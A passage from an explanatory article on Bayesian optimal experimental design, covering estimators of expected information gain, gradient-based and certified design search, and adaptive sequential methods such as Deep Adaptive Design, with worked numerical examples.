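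This only pays if the corrections also vary little from one outcome to the next, and Goda and colleagues achieve that by pairing samples. To calculate one correction, the computer averages the likelihoods over all the inner draws, which gives p̂, and over the first and second halves separately, which gives p̂ₐ and p̂_b. The correction is

Z = ½ (log p̂ₐ + log p̂_b) − log p̂

If the relative errors of the two halves are u and v, the relative error of the whole is (u + v)/2. The first-order terms cancel, so Z is approximately −(u − v)²/8. Doubling the number of inner draws halves the typical size of Z and divides its variance by four, while doubling the computation per sample. The optimal allocation therefore uses about 2.8 times fewer samples at each successive level. The work falls by a factor of √2 from one level to the next, so the total stays bounded however many levels there are.

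As a result, reaching an accuracy of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² computations, compared with 1/ε³ for nested Monte Carlo. The typical error after C computations falls as C^(−1/2), the ordinary Monte Carlo rate. The proof requires that the ratio of likelihood to marginal likelihood does not take extreme values too often.

Stopping at level L leaves a small bias, which the user keeps within the required accuracy. A 2022 version by Goda and others, described in Rainforth and colleagues' review, removes this bias. It picks a level ℓ at random, with a probability r(ℓ) that shrinks as the level rises, and divides the correction at that level by r(ℓ). If r(ℓ) is proportional to 2^(−τℓ), τ must be above 1 to keep the average amount of computation finite and below 2 to keep the variance finite.

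Goda and colleagues tested their method at an accuracy of 0.0005 nats, using Laplace-based importance sampling throughout. In a linear model with two unknowns, it took less than 1/380 as much computation as nested Monte Carlo, and less than 1/50 as much when the model included ten repetitions of the experiment. In the drug study, it took about 1/30 as much for each of three sampling schedules. The best schedule, which spaced the samples increasingly far apart over time, had an EIG of 10.74 nats, compared with 10.63 and 10.21 for the other two.

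These savings are proportional to 1/ε, because the computation required by the two methods grows as 1/ε² and 1/ε³. At an accuracy of 0.005 nats, a thirtyfold saving would become roughly threefold, and that accuracy is already enough to separate schedules that differ by 0.11 nats. Multilevel Monte Carlo is most valuable when designs are nearly tied or when the user needs the EIG itself to several digits.

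### Expensive simulators

In engineering, a single likelihood calculation may require a simulation of a machine part or a lung. One option is to replace the simulator with a faster substitute, such as a polynomial or a neural network fitted to a modest number of runs. Huan and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Duong and others for models with normal noise, which shows that if the substitute approaches the simulator closely enough for every design, the designs that maximise the approximate EIG approach those that maximise the exact EIG.

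Dinkel, Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models*, keep the simulator but run it far less often. Their method applies when the experimenter is choosing from a finite list of designs. Adding measurement noise to a simulator's output takes almost no computation, so they use the same N runs for the outer and inner averages, leaving out of each inner average the run that generated the outcome. They also average over 100 noise values per run and use the same prior draws for every design, so that an unlucky draw affects all designs alike.

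The algorithm then eliminates designs in rounds. In each round it adds eight prior draws and estimates the EIG of every remaining design. It resamples the differences between the leading design and each other design to estimate the probability that the leader is really better. It eliminates a design once this probability exceeds 99% in three consecutive rounds.

In a test with 100 unknowns and ten designs, the best two designs had EIGs of 8.49 and 8.08 nats. The algorithm found the best one in all 1,000 trials. When the inner average included the generating run, it needed about a hundredth of the simulator runs that an equal division of effort among the designs needed. The saving was similar for choosing among four ventilation protocols to calibrate a lung model, and more than tenfold for choosing among 15 blood-sampling schedules.

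If the inner average includes the generating run, it can't be smaller than 1/N times the likelihood in the numerator, so no estimate of EIG can exceed log N. This limit shrinks the estimated differences between informative designs. Leaving the run out gives the usual upward bias of nested Monte Carlo. In most of the cases that Dinkel and colleagues examined, this bias grew with the true EIG, which exaggerated the differences between designs and made the best one easier to identify. They present this as a tendency they observed, and the four-unknown example from Huan and colleagues is an exception.

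The last test was to choose among 12 ways of loading a metal specimen to learn seven properties of the material. With 1,000 simulator runs, the estimated EIG of the top-ranked design was 6.7 nats with the generating run included and 26.2 without it. Including the run underestimates EIG on average and limits the estimate to ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, which the first figure nearly reaches. Leaving it out overestimates EIG on average, so the true value could lie anywhere between the two estimates. Both methods ranked the same design first but disagreed about which came second. The algorithm picked the top-ranked design in every trial, but each trial drew its data from the same 1,000 runs that had identified that design as the best.

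## How is the best design found?

Scoring designs one at a time is practical when the experimenter has a short list, such as the 12 ways of loading a metal specimen. But many designs consist of numbers that can take any value in a range. In the shopping experiment mentioned earlier, each question asks a person to compare two baskets of three goods, so each design has six quantities. Ten possible values for each quantity give a million questions, and at one second per EIG estimate, a computer would need more than eleven days to score them all.

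Some search methods score far fewer candidates. Bayesian optimisation fits a smooth surface to the estimates made so far, then scores a design where the surface is high or uncertain. Coordinate-exchange methods change one element of the design at a time and keep the changes that help. Rainforth and colleagues point out that such methods still need many separate EIG estimates. The methods also work poorly for designs with many elements, partly because they make little use of gradients, which show what small changes would improve a design.

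### Learned approximations

Nested Monte Carlo, the standard estimator, is wasteful because it starts afresh for every simulated outcome. Two similar sets of drug concentrations have similar marginal likelihoods, but the work done on the first does nothing for the second. *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2019) replaces these separate averages with a single learned function. For a given design, the computer simulates many outcomes and fits a probability density q(y|ξ) to them. It then uses q in place of the marginal likelihood:

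U(ξ) = E[ log p(y|θ,ξ) − log q(y|ξ) ]

Subtracting the EIG cancels the likelihood and leaves

U(ξ) − EIG(ξ) = E[ log p(y|ξ) − log q(y|ξ) ]

The right side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true marginal likelihood from the learned one, which is never negative. U is therefore an upper bound on the EIG and equals it only when q is exact. The computer trains q by adjusting it to make U as low as possible. In the mixed water test with 10% errors, the true probability of a positive report is 0.5 and the EIG is 0.531 bits. If q put that probability at 0.6, U would be 0.560 bits.

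The other form of EIG contains the posterior, and a learned posterior q(θ|y,ξ) can take its place:

B(ξ) = E[ log q(θ|y,ξ) − log p(θ) ]

The difference now has the opposite sign:

EIG(ξ) − B(ξ) = E[ log p(θ|y,ξ) − log q(θ|y,ξ) ]

This is the divergence of the true posterior from the learned one, averaged over outcomes, so B is a lower bound. David Barber and Felix Agakov introduced B in 2003 as a bound on mutual information, and *TestBED* (2026) credits the 2019 paper with bringing it to experimental design. The bound also follows from Bernardo's argument, because B is the gain in logarithmic reward that an experimenter expects when reporting q instead of the true posterior, and under a proper score no report has a higher expected reward than the true posterior.

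After a positive result in the water test, the true probabilities of the four wells are 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. If the learned posterior is 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and is off in the same way after a negative result, B is 0.478 bits. If the learned posterior leaves out laboratory errors and gives two wells a probability of zero, B is minus infinity.

Learning a density takes work proportional to K + N, where K is the number of training steps and N is the number of simulated outcomes in the final average. Nested Monte Carlo takes work proportional to N × M, where M is the number of inner draws per outcome. With learning, the typical error falls at the ordinary Monte Carlo rate, but the estimate converges to the best bound that the chosen family of densities allows, not to the EIG itself. The proof also assumes that training finds the best member of the family, which often doesn't happen with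 neural networks.

In two of the 2019 paper's tests, each method had the same computing budget. One test compared two groups, with two unknowns and ten readings, and the other offered prices to a simulated consumer to learn what the consumer would pay. The table gives mean squared errors (squared bias plus variance).

| Estimator | Two-group comparison | Consumer preference |
|---|---|---|
| Learned posterior (lower bound) | 0.020 | 0.051 |
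| Learned marginal likelihood (upper bound) | 0.081 | 0.0031 |
| Nested Monte Carlo | 5.0 | 0.16 |
| Nested Monte Carlo with learned inner draws | 0.0068 | 0.013 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.0017 | 0.18 |

The Laplace approximation was the most accurate in the first test, as expected for a linear model with normal noise. The learned methods were more accurate in the other tests. A rough guide is to approximate either the target or the outcome, whichever has fewer dimensions.

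A gap between the bound and the EIG matters most when it differs between designs. In the earlier example of a sensor that cannot show which side of it the source is on, the posterior might have peaks at +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If q has to be normal, the best choice is one wide curve that covers both peaks, and B falls 1.61 nats short of the true information, whereas the Laplace approximation overestimated it. A search that uses B will therefore favour designs whose posteriors are easy to approximate. A more flexible q reduces the problem. *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design with Normalizing Flows* (2024) obtains one from normalizing flows, which are neural networks that transform a simple distribution into a complicated one.

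### The contrastive bound

More sampling can also make up for a poor approximation. Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments*, obtained a lower bound from the nested estimator by making one change. The nested estimator averages the likelihoods that L new targets from the prior give to a simulated outcome y. Foster and colleagues add θ₀, the target that generated y, to that average:

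C(ξ) = E[ log p(y|θ₀,ξ) − log ( (1/(L+1)) Σ p(y|θₗ,ξ) ) ], where l runs from 0 to L

They call the L new targets contrastive samples. The ratio R of the average likelihood to the true marginal likelihood shows why including θ₀ reverses the direction of the bound. Either estimate differs from the EIG by the average of −log R. When all the targets in the average come from the prior, R is 1 on average, and the estimate has the upward bias of nested Monte Carlo.

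R tends to be larger when the average includes θ₀, which produced y. For a given y, L + 1 targets can be drawn in two ways: all from the prior, or one, in a random position, from the posterior, as θ₀ is, and the others from the prior. By Bayes' rule, any particular set of targets is R times as probable under the second scheme as under the first, so the average of log R under the second equals the average of R log R under the first. Because R log R is convex and R averages 1 under the first scheme, this average is at least 1 × log 1 = 0. On average, the contrastive estimate is therefore never above the EIG.

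When both estimates use the same number of draws from the prior, the true value lies between them. For the water test, the contrastive bound rises towards 0.53 bits as the nested estimate falls towards the same value.

| Draws from the prior | Contrastive lower bound (bits) | Nested upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

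The contrastive bound can't exceed ln(L+1) nats, for the same reason that including the generating run limited the estimates of Dinkel and colleagues to ln N. The bound measures how well y identifies which of L + 1 candidates produced it, and even perfect identification provides only ln(L+1) nats. The best blood-sampling schedule in the drug study had an EIG of 10.74 nats, so a contrastive bound would need at least 46,000 samples per outcome to reach it.

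To get past this ceiling, Foster and colleagues introduced adaptive contrastive estimation (ACE), which uses importance sampling to draw the contrastive samples from a learned posterior q(θ|y) instead of the prior. With no contrastive samples, ACE reduces to the Barber–Agakov bound B. Each extra sample can only raise the ACE bound, which for a given q can exceed B by at most ln(L+1). The bound equals the EIG if q is the exact posterior, and otherwise approaches it as L grows without limit. Leaving θ₀ out of the same weighted average gives an upper bound, which is the nested estimator with learned inner draws listed in the earlier table.

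Upper and lower bounds on the EIG can be enough to rank two designs without computing it exactly. If the lower bound for one design is above the upper bound for another, the first design has the higher EIG, apart from the small sampling error in the bounds. This holds only under the assumed model.

### Improving the design during training

When a design can vary continuously, the computer can follow the slope of the EIG instead of scoring separate candidates. The spring's reading is y = θx + σε, where ε is standard normal noise. If the computer draws θ and ε first, the simulated reading is a smooth function of the weight x with slope θ, so the computer can differentiate an estimate of EIG with respect to x and move x in the direction that increases the estimate. Each step needs only a rough estimate from a few draws, because the errors average out over many steps.

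Huan and Marzouk (2012), in *Gradient-based stochastic optimization methods in Bayesian experimental design*, applied this idea to the nested estimator on a sensor-placement problem, with a polynomial substitute for the simulator. One version takes fresh random draws at every step and shrinks the step size in proportion to 1/k at step k. The step sizes have an infinite sum, so the search can reach any design, but their squares have a finite sum, so the noise dies away. The other fixes the draws at the start, which turns the problem into an ordinary optimisation, and repeats the whole process with new draws.

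Both versions maximize the nested estimate, so its bias can lead them to the wrong design, and taking more steps does not help. The unbiased multilevel method of 2022 removes this bias, but in 2023 Rainforth and colleagues knew of no experiments comparing it with the learned bounds.

Foster and colleagues instead maximise a lower bound over the design and the learned approximation q together. Each step simulates a small batch of targets and outcomes, then adjusts q to tighten the bound and the design to raise it. This approach needs a lower bound because an upper bound would have to be minimised over q but maximised over the design. Maximising over the design would then favour designs for which q is still poor, because errors in q inflate their scores.

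The table compares designs found by ACE with those from other methods. Each pair of numbers is a lower and an upper bound on the EIG, in nats.

| Problem | Numbers in the design | EIG with ACE | EIG with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two times to count infections among ten people | 2 | 0.983 | 0.973 (Bayesian optimisation) |
| Regression with 20 readings and 20 coefficients | 400 | 16.1 to 20.7 | 7.3 to 9.6 (Bayesian optimisation) |
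| Choosing compounds to test for binding to a receptor | 100 | 1.0835 to 1.0852 | 1.0191 to 1.0227 (experts) |

With two numbers to choose, gradients improved the EIG by about 1%. With 400, they roughly doubled it, and the intervals are far enough apart to indicate a real difference. The Barber–Agakov and prior-based contrastive bounds did about as well as ACE in the regression problem, so the advantage came from using gradients, not from the choice of bound. The intervals for the three bounds overlap and are each about five nats wide, so the results don't establish which design is best. The learned posterior did help in the final evaluation, which used 2,500 contrastive samples. The prior-based bound could not have exceeded 7.8 nats with that many samples, but the ACE bound reached 16.1.

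Bayesian optimisation was at a disadvantage in the regression problem because each of its EIG estimates took 1,000 training steps and the total time was limited to 15 minutes. Foster and colleagues removed this disadvantage in another test, which divided an advertising budget among regions. This problem has an exact formula for EIG, and they gave it to Bayesian optimisation but not to the gradient methods. Bayesian optimisation still performed poorly with six or more regions. The prior-based contrastive bound also got worse as the number of regions grew, because fewer of its samples landed near the true target.

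In the compound-testing problem, an earlier study had screened 150 million compounds by computer, and its scientists had picked the best of six candidate designs for laboratory tests. Foster and colleagues scaled that design down to 100 compounds and compared it with ACE's design, which was about 6% better, a small but clear gain.

### Simulators without likelihoods

Many scientific models are implicit, meaning they can simulate outcomes but have no usable formula for the outcomes' probabilities. A model with nuisance parameters is often implicit too, because averaging over those parameters rarely gives a formula.

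The Barber–Agakov bound needs no change because it uses simulated outcomes but not their likelihoods. Another option in the 2019 paper is to learn two densities, one for the outcome given the target and one for the outcome alone, and average the logarithm of their ratio. Errors in the first density lower the estimate and errors in the second raise it, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. But its total error cannot exceed the sum of the learned densities' divergences from the true densities, so the estimate becomes accurate as both learned densities approach the true ones.

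The ratio can also be estimated by training a classifier to distinguish outcomes simulated from one value of θ from an equal number simulated from values of θ drawn from the prior. The odds it assigns to the first group approach p(y|θ,ξ)/p(y|ξ), and EIG is the average logarithm of this ratio. Steven Kleinegesse and Michael Gutmann proposed a method of this kind that fits a separate classifier for every simulated pair of θ and y. In a test with nuisance parameters, "Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design" (2019) found a mean squared error of 0.21 for this method, 0.005 for the learned posterior and 0.003 for the two learned densities.

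A critic network does the same job for all pairs at once. It takes a target and an outcome and returns a number T(θ,y), which training pushes up for pairs that belong together and down for pairs matched at random. For any such function,

EIG(ξ) ≥ E[ T(θ,y) ] − log E′[ exp T(θ,y) ]

where E averages over matching pairs and E′ over random ones. If T is the logarithm of the true ratio, the second term is log 1 = 0 and the first is the EIG. Kleinegesse and Gutmann showed in 2020 that one can train the critic and the design together. Another use of a critic is to replace the likelihood in the contrastive bound. Foster and colleagues prove that any non-negative function in that place still gives a valid lower bound, and the ln(L+1) ceiling still applies.

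*Supercharging Simulation-Based Inference for Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (Klein, Neiswanger and colleagues, 2026) connects these estimators to the neural networks that particle physicists, astronomers and neuroscientists already use to fit simulators to data. A network that learns posteriors gives the Barber–Agakov bound, and one that learns ratios gives a contrastive bound. For networks that learn likelihoods, the paper presents the ratio of two learned densities as a new estimator, although the 2019 paper used the same formula with simpler densities.

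One study found that the search was a bigger obstacle to good designs than the estimator. Expected information gain (EIG) often has several peaks, and gradient ascent from a single starting point can stop on a low one. The study's procedure starts from many designs in parallel, retrains the network that estimates EIG on simulations at the current designs, moves each design in the direction that raises its estimate, and keeps the design with the highest estimate. A temporary penalty keeps the designs from clustering, since the network would otherwise have little training data elsewhere. Across standard benchmarks, the procedure matched or beat existing methods, by up to 22%. It requires more simulations and a differentiable simulator. Choosing the highest of many learned estimates can also favour a design whose EIG the network has overestimated, so the chosen design needs a separate evaluation.

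### Limits on estimating mutual information

The critic's bound holds for exact averages, but the computer has to estimate them from samples. If the EIG is 20 nats, the average of exp T over random pairs depends mostly on pairs that fit each other by chance. Such pairs have a probability of roughly e⁻²⁰, or one in 500 million, so a million random pairs will probably include none. The computer then underestimates the second term, and its "lower bound" can exceed the EIG. In the two-group comparison, this kind of critic had a mean squared error of 5.2, about as bad as nested Monte Carlo.

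Using the same samples more cleverly cannot fully solve this problem. Suppose a method uses only N pairs of targets and outcomes, and returns a lower bound on their mutual information that is almost always correct, whatever process produced the pairs. Now suppose the pairs are instead drawn at random, with replacement, from a list of 50N² pairs that the original process generated in advance. The chance of drawing any entry twice is at most 1%, and without a repeat the sample is indistinguishable from one drawn from the original process. But the mutual information under the list is at most ln(50N²) nats, the most information needed to identify an entry. Since the method cannot distinguish the two cases, its bound can't safely exceed about 2 ln N + 4 nats in either. With 1,000 pairs the limit is about 18 nats, and multiplying the sample by 1,000 adds only 14. David McAllester and Karl Stratos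 proved a general limit of this logarithmic kind in 2018.

The argument assumes that the method has access only to samples. In experimental design, the experimenter usually has a formula for the prior, which rules out the substitute list. The Barber–Agakov bound and ACE use that formula, so they can certify large information gains if the learned posterior is good. The limit matters more when the prior is also available only through samples, as it may be after earlier experiments have updated it.

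### Discrete designs and certified bounds

Gradients can't be used directly when the design is a choice from a list, because there are no small steps between the options. Choosing five sensor positions out of 200, for example, gives about 2.5 billion combinations. Foster and colleagues note that their bounds remain valid for such designs and suggest replacing the choice with a continuous one during the search, or making random changes and keeping the good ones. Rainforth and colleagues say that the problem still needs work. A greedy search, which adds the best single sensor at each stage, needs only 990 evaluations in this example, but it can miss sensors that are informative only in combination.

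Doumbouya, Vidard and Zahm (2026), in *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design*, make each evaluation very cheap. They derive upper and lower bounds on EIG that contain no learned density and no nested average. The simplest case is a single reading with normal noise of known variance σ². The noise entropy is then known, and only the entropy of the reading itself is missing. Among all distributions with a given variance, the normal has the highest entropy, which gives an upper bound. Among all those with a given average squared slope of log p(y|ξ), taken with respect to y, it has the lowest entropy, which gives a lower bound. Writing J for that average squared slope,

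½ ln( 1/(J σ²) ) ≤ EIG ≤ ½ ln( Var(y)/σ² )

If the reading is normal, J equals 1/Var(y) and the two bounds are equal, as they are for the spring. If the reading is far from normal, the bounds can be loose. Suppose θ is close to either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the instrument measures it with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The reading reveals the sign, so the EIG is about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the bounds are about 0 and 2.31 nats.

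For many sensors, matrices replace the variances and J. The computer estimates them once, from simulator runs that cover all possible sensors, and can then score any subset with matrix algebra alone. Doumbouya and colleagues also prove that the subset with the highest lower bound has an EIG within a certain distance of the best possible, and that this distance shrinks to zero as the model approaches the linear, normal case. A greedy search may not find that subset.

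Doumbouya and colleagues tested the method on a simulated fluid flow with 200 possible sensor positions, where the goal was to infer the starting state. The upper and lower bounds were indistinguishable when the equation was linear and moved apart as the flow became more nonlinear. The pair of bounds that measures the gain over having no data was tightest when there were few sensors, while the pair that measures the loss compared with using every sensor was better suited to many. At the strongest nonlinearity, the second pair covered almost the whole plotted range when there were few sensors. It also needs the EIG of the full set of sensors, which the researchers estimated by nested Monte Carlo.

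The matrices come from either the simulator's gradients or a neural network. The gradients preserve the guarantee, apart from sampling error, but they can require heavy computation and give wide intervals for strongly nonlinear flows. The network gave narrower intervals in those cases, but its approximation errors can push a bound past the true EIG, so those intervals are not certified.

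## How is a whole sequence of experiments planned?

The search methods above settle every design before any data arrive. An experimenter who runs several experiments can often do better by looking at each result before choosing the next design. An interviewer who has heard a participant's first few answers, for example, can skip questions whose answers are now easy to predict. The traditional way to plan such a sequence is a loop:

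1. Take the prior as the current belief about the target.
2. Find the design with the highest EIG under the current belief.
3. Run that experiment and observe the outcome.
4. Update the belief with Bayes' rule and return to step 2.

Let the history, h_t, be the list of all designs and outcomes up to experiment t. Step 2 then maximises

EIG(ξ_t | h_(t−1)) = H[p(θ|h_(t−1))] − E[ H[p(θ|h_t)] ]

which is the usual formula with the latest posterior in place of the prior. The loop works perfectly for the town with four wells, which has its answer after two tests.

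One drawback of the loop is that it does its heavy computation during the experiment, because steps 2 and 4 both depend on the latest outcome. A survey participant would have to wait for each question. In *Deep Adaptive Design*, Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021) timed a version of the loop on a simulated search for two hidden sources. Choosing 30 measurement locations took 8,963 seconds, or about five minutes per location.

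The loop's other fault is that it is greedy, meaning that each pass picks the experiment with the highest immediate gain without accounting for what that experiment would make possible later.

### Two hidden bits

Suppose each of two hidden bits is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an experimenter only wants to know whether they differ. The experimenter has time for two experiments. Each one can either read one bit exactly or directly test whether the bits differ, and the direct test is right 70% of the time.

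| Plan | Gain from the first experiment (bits) | Gain from the second (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one bit, then the other | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run the direct test twice | 0.119 | 0.100 | 0.219 |
| Run the direct test, then read one bit | 0.119 | 0 | 0.119 |

Reading one bit yields no information about the target, because the other bit is still equally likely to match it or not. The greedy rule therefore starts with the direct test. Reading one bit would still yield nothing after that, so the rule repeats the direct test and ends with 0.219 bits of information, whereas reading both bits would have given certainty. However large the budget, the greedy rule never reads a bit, because one bit alone remains uninformative and another direct test still adds a little. Ten direct tests yield about 0.68 bits, less than reading both bits would.

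An experimenter who scored pairs of experiments together would find the right plan. But a plan that fixes every design in advance, called a batch design, cannot respond to the data. The best plan has to account for future experiments and also adapt to the results of earlier ones.

### The information in a whole sequence

Such a plan is a rule instead of a list of designs. A design policy, π, maps the history so far to the next design, so that ξ_t = π(h_(t−1)). A batch design is a policy that ignores the history, and the greedy loop is a policy too, though a slow one to apply. The total EIG of a policy over T experiments is the expected drop in entropy from the prior to the final posterior:

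EIG(π) = E[ H[p(θ)] − H[p(θ|h_T)] ]

The total EIG of a sequence of experiments is the expected sum of the gains at each step, as in the rows of the table above. This holds even when each design depends on the results so far, because the entropy after each intermediate experiment cancels. The greedy loop maximises each gain given the choices already made, but it can miss the largest total because an early choice affects how large the later gains can be.

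Bayes' rule gives a second form, which Foster and colleagues used to avoid the intermediate posteriors altogether:

EIG(π) = E[ log p(h_T|θ,π) − log p(h_T|π) ]

If each outcome depends only on the target and the current design, the first term is easy to calculate, because p(h_T|θ,π) is the product of the likelihoods p(y_t|θ,ξ_t). The second term is harder to calculate because it is the logarithm of a marginal likelihood, which is an average over θ.

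### Planning backwards

The classical way to find the best policy is dynamic programming, which starts from the last experiment and works back to the first. Huan and Marzouk (2016), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, set the problem up with a state s that contains the current belief and any physical facts that matter, such as where a measuring vehicle is. The value of a state is the most that the experimenter can expect to gain from there on:

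V_t(s) = max over ξ of E[ r_t + V_(t+1)(s′) ]

Here r_t is the immediate reward of experiment t, which can include its cost, and s′ is the state after the experiment. In the simplest version, the reward is the information gained at each step. Huan and Marzouk instead count all the information at the end, as the divergence of the final posterior from the prior, which gives the same total on average.

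In the two-bit example, the calculation starts with one experiment left. The remaining value is 1 bit if the experimenter has already read one bit, and 0.100 bits if they have done one direct test. One step earlier, reading a bit is worth 0 + 1 = 1 bit and the direct test is worth 0.119 + 0.100 = 0.219 bits, so the best policy is to read a bit first. The greedy rule drops V_(t+1) from the equation.

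Planning is difficult because there are so many states. With ten designs and ten outcomes per experiment, four experiments have 100 million possible histories. Huan and Marzouk approximated the value of a state with a polynomial in the mean and log-variance of the current belief and the position of the vehicle. They fitted the polynomial to states simulated with random designs, then refitted it to states simulated with the resulting policy. In one test, a deliberately poor choice of random designs led to a first policy with an average reward of −1.20. The average rose to 0.65 after one round of refitting and stayed near 0.7 in later rounds.

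Their main example was a vehicle that moves along a line to measure a chemical leak. The source is probably near position 0, the vehicle starts at 5.5, and a known wind will blow the plume 10 units to the right before the second and last measurement. The reward is the information gained, in nats, minus a penalty for each measurement and for movement. Under the greedy policy, the vehicle usually moved left for an immediate reading and then had to follow the plume to the right. Under the planned policy, it usually moved right at once and was there when the plume arrived. The average reward was 0.15 for the planned policy and 0.07 for the greedy one, each with a standard error of 0.02.

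A second version of the example favoured reacting to data. The vehicle had a much more precise sensor, but could use it only if the first reading had cut the variance of the belief from 4 to below 3. The planned policy went left for an informative first reading. It qualified to use the sensor in about 55% of simulations and had an average reward of 0.26, compared with 8% and 0.15 for a batch design. These problems had a single unknown. Huan and Marzouk stored the belief as a grid of points, which they consider practical for one or perhaps two unknowns.

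### Deep Adaptive Design

In 2021, Foster and colleagues replaced the search over states with a neural network that acts as the policy. Their method, Deep Adaptive Design (DAD), does all the heavy computation before the experiment starts. This computation is amortised, since the experimenter trains the network once and can then use it for every participant in a survey.

The network's first part, an encoder, turns each design and its outcome into a list of numbers. The network adds these lists together, and its second part turns the sum into the next design. Adding the lists discards the order of the experiments, but Foster and colleagues prove that the best policy does not need the order when each outcome depends only on the target and its own design. The sum also has the same length for any number of experiments, so the same network can choose every design.

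The network is trained on simulated sequences of T experiments, called rollouts. For each rollout, the computer draws a target θ₀ from the prior and starts with an empty history. At each step, the network proposes a design, the model simulates an outcome, and the computer adds both to the history. The computer then scores the complete history h_T with the contrastive bound, using h_T in place of a single outcome. The score is the logarithm of a ratio, the likelihood of h_T under θ₀ divided by its average likelihood across θ₀ and L contrastive samples.

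Suppose the bad well is well 1, and an error-free laboratory finds that a mixture of wells 1 and 2 and a mixture of wells 1 and 3 are both positive. That history has a likelihood of 1 for well 1 and 0 for the others. If the three contrastive samples are wells 2, 4 and 4, the average likelihood over well 1 and those samples is 1/4, and the rollout scores 2 bits. If one of the three is well 1, the average is 1/2 and the score is 1 bit. The computer calculates these scores without calculating a posterior. On average, the score falls short of the total EIG by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/L, and the usual ceiling of ln(L+1) nats still applies.

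Gradient ascent then adjusts the network to raise the score. A small change in the first design alters the first simulated outcome, which alters the second design, and so on to the end of the rollout. Automatic differentiation follows this whole chain, so the gradient includes the first design's effect on later steps, and the network can learn to plan. Yes-or-no outcomes can't change by small amounts, so the computer can't differentiate through them. Summing over all possible histories is practical only for short sequences, since 20 yes-or-no questions have more than a million. For longer sequences, the computer uses the score-function estimator, which adjusts the network to make the answers in high-scoring rollouts more probable.

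During the real experiment the network stays fixed. The experimenter enters the history and reads off the next design.

Foster and colleagues tested DAD on three simulated problems. In the first, a sensor takes 30 measurements of the combined signal from two hidden sources in two dimensions. In the second, a psychologist asks 20 questions of the form "Would you prefer £R today, or £100 in D days?" to learn how a person discounts future rewards. In the third, the experimenter chooses when to make each of four infection counts. The table compares DAD with the best fixed designs and with a step-by-step method that recomputed the posterior during the experiment. Each pair of numbers gives the lower and upper bounds on total EIG, in nats.

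| Problem | Fixed designs | Step-by-step method | DAD | Computing time during the experiment, step-by-step and DAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden sources | 8.84 to 8.91 | 8.78 to 9.06 | 10.93 to 12.38 | 8,963 s and 0.05 s |
| Money now or later | 2.52 | 4.45 to 4.54 | 5.02 to 5.12 | 25 s and 0.09 s |
| Infection counts | 2.02 | 2.08 | 2.11 | 1,935 s and 0.005 s |

DAD is much faster than the step-by-step method. It clearly gained the most information on the first two problems and roughly tied on the third, where its lead over the step-by-step method was about one standard error. In the source problem, its measurements spiralled outwards until one gave a strong signal, then clustered around that spot. Sixteen separately trained networks performed about equally well.

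DAD's lead over the step-by-step method reflects more than the benefit of planning ahead. In the source problem, the step-by-step method did no better than designs fixed in advance, even though it could react to its data. Foster and colleagues point out that it had to approximate the posterior at every step, and a poor approximation leads to poor designs. They isolated the effect of planning in a smaller problem with one source on a line, a prior centred on 0 and two measurements, where they could calculate the greedy designs exactly. The greedy policy measures first at 0, where a reading cannot show which side the source is on, and then picks a side at random. DAD measured first at about −0.4 and then to the right of that point. Its first reading was less informative than the greedy policy's, but its two readings together gave more information.

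DAD requires a formula for the likelihood, designs that vary continuously, and outcomes that are independent of one another once the target and designs are known.

### Simulators and reinforcement learning

*Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (Ivanova, Foster and colleagues, 2021) removes two of these restrictions with iDAD, a method built for simulators. A critic network, which now reads the complete history, replaces the likelihood and is trained together with the policy. Ivanova and colleagues tried the critic in the contrastive bound and in another lower bound that has no ceiling but is noisier. Once trained, the critic also gives an approximate posterior from the real data.

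The outcomes no longer need to be independent given the target. Infection counts at successive times in one epidemic are dependent, and so are the two hidden bits, since anyone who knows whether the bits differ can work out the second from the first. For such problems, Ivanova and colleagues replaced the sum over experiments with a network that reads the history in order. For independent outcomes they used attention, which lets the network weigh the experiments against one another before combining them. In a test with two sources and ten measurements, attention raised the information from 7.14 to 7.75 nats. DAD, which had access to the likelihood, reached 7.97, and the best fixed designs reached 5.55. The step-by-step method reached only 4.64, below the 4.79 of random measurements. Choosing each measurement greedily probably doesn't fully explain that result.

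In a drug study with five patients treated one after another, the policy sampled the second patient earlier if the first result suggested fast elimination of the drug. For a simulated epidemic with no usable likelihood, the lower bound on the information gained from five counts was 3.92 nats for iDAD, 3.75 for the best fixed times and 2.67 for equally spaced times. The small lead over the best fixed times depends partly on how tight each bound is.

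iDAD still needs to differentiate the simulator's output with respect to the design. Many simulators do not allow this, and a choice from a list of designs has no derivative. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions pay off, does not need one. Blau, Bonilla and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Sequential Experimental Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that training a policy can be reduced to a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions that reinforcement learning solves. Their method, RL-BOED, can handle designs from a list, and it was also meant to explore more widely than gradient ascent does.

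The reward can be the contrastive score at the end of the rollout, or the increase in that score after each experiment. Both add up to the same total, but with stepwise rewards the program can tell sooner which designs helped. The policy does not become greedy as long as the program maximises the sum of these rewards. In the two-bit problem, reading the first bit gives no reward on average, and the program has to learn that doing so makes a whole bit of information available later. Lim, Novoseller and colleagues (2022), in *Policy-Based Bayesian Experimental Design for Non-Differentiable Implicit Models*, combined this approach with bounds that need no likelihood. They found it competitive with existing methods on three test problems.

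### Retraining during the experiment

A fixed policy must work for every history that might occur. The number of possible histories grows with each experiment, so the history that does occur may resemble few of those used in training. Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *Step-DAD*, give this as one reason to keep training the policy while the experiment runs. Another is that the real process may differ from the model that simulated the training histories.

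Their method depends on splitting the total EIG at any step τ:

total EIG = EIG of steps 1 to τ + E[ EIG of the remaining steps, given h_τ ]

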